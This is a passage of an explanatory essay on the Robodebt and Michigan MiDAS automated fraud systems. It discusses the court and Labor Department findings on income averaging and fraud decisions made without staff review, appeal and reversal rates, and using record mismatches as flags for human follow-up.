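The 31% appeal rate is still more than four times Michigan's. A company facing a fine can usually pay a lawyer and has its records in an office, so if the algorithm had led to much worse legal work, firms would have had the means and motive to object. Analysts spent about as long on each finished case in both groups, and the trial did not measure the time managers saved by no longer assigning cases.

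### The same match, used as a flag

Both fraud systems failed partly because their rules were unlawful, and more accurate software would not have changed that. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but the law did not allow the government to base a debt on the result. In Michigan, the US Department of Labor concluded that making fraud findings without any staff assessment of intent violated federal law. The two cases are therefore weak evidence against tools that bring a disability claim forward or show social workers a summary of a family's history.

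Matching income records can be lawful and useful. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan saw nothing inherently wrong with spreading wages over a quarter to investigate an overpayment, but objected to a finding of fraud based on that alone. If a mismatch were used as a flag, a member of staff would ask the employer when the person had worked. Many cases would end once the employer replied, before anyone contacted the claimant.

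The legal failures and the missing staff are connected, though. Employees applying the averaging rule to one person at a time might have noticed that it contradicted the person's payslips, and they could have handled far fewer cases. But the reversal of 44% of the cases that had an investigator suggests that adding staff is not enough if they must follow the same rule.

Since August 2015, Michigan's staff have decided every fraud case and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. This brought back the work MiDAS was meant to remove. In the year to September 2016, judges still reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions that reached them, including decisions unrelated to fraud, though some of those decisions probably dated from before the change.
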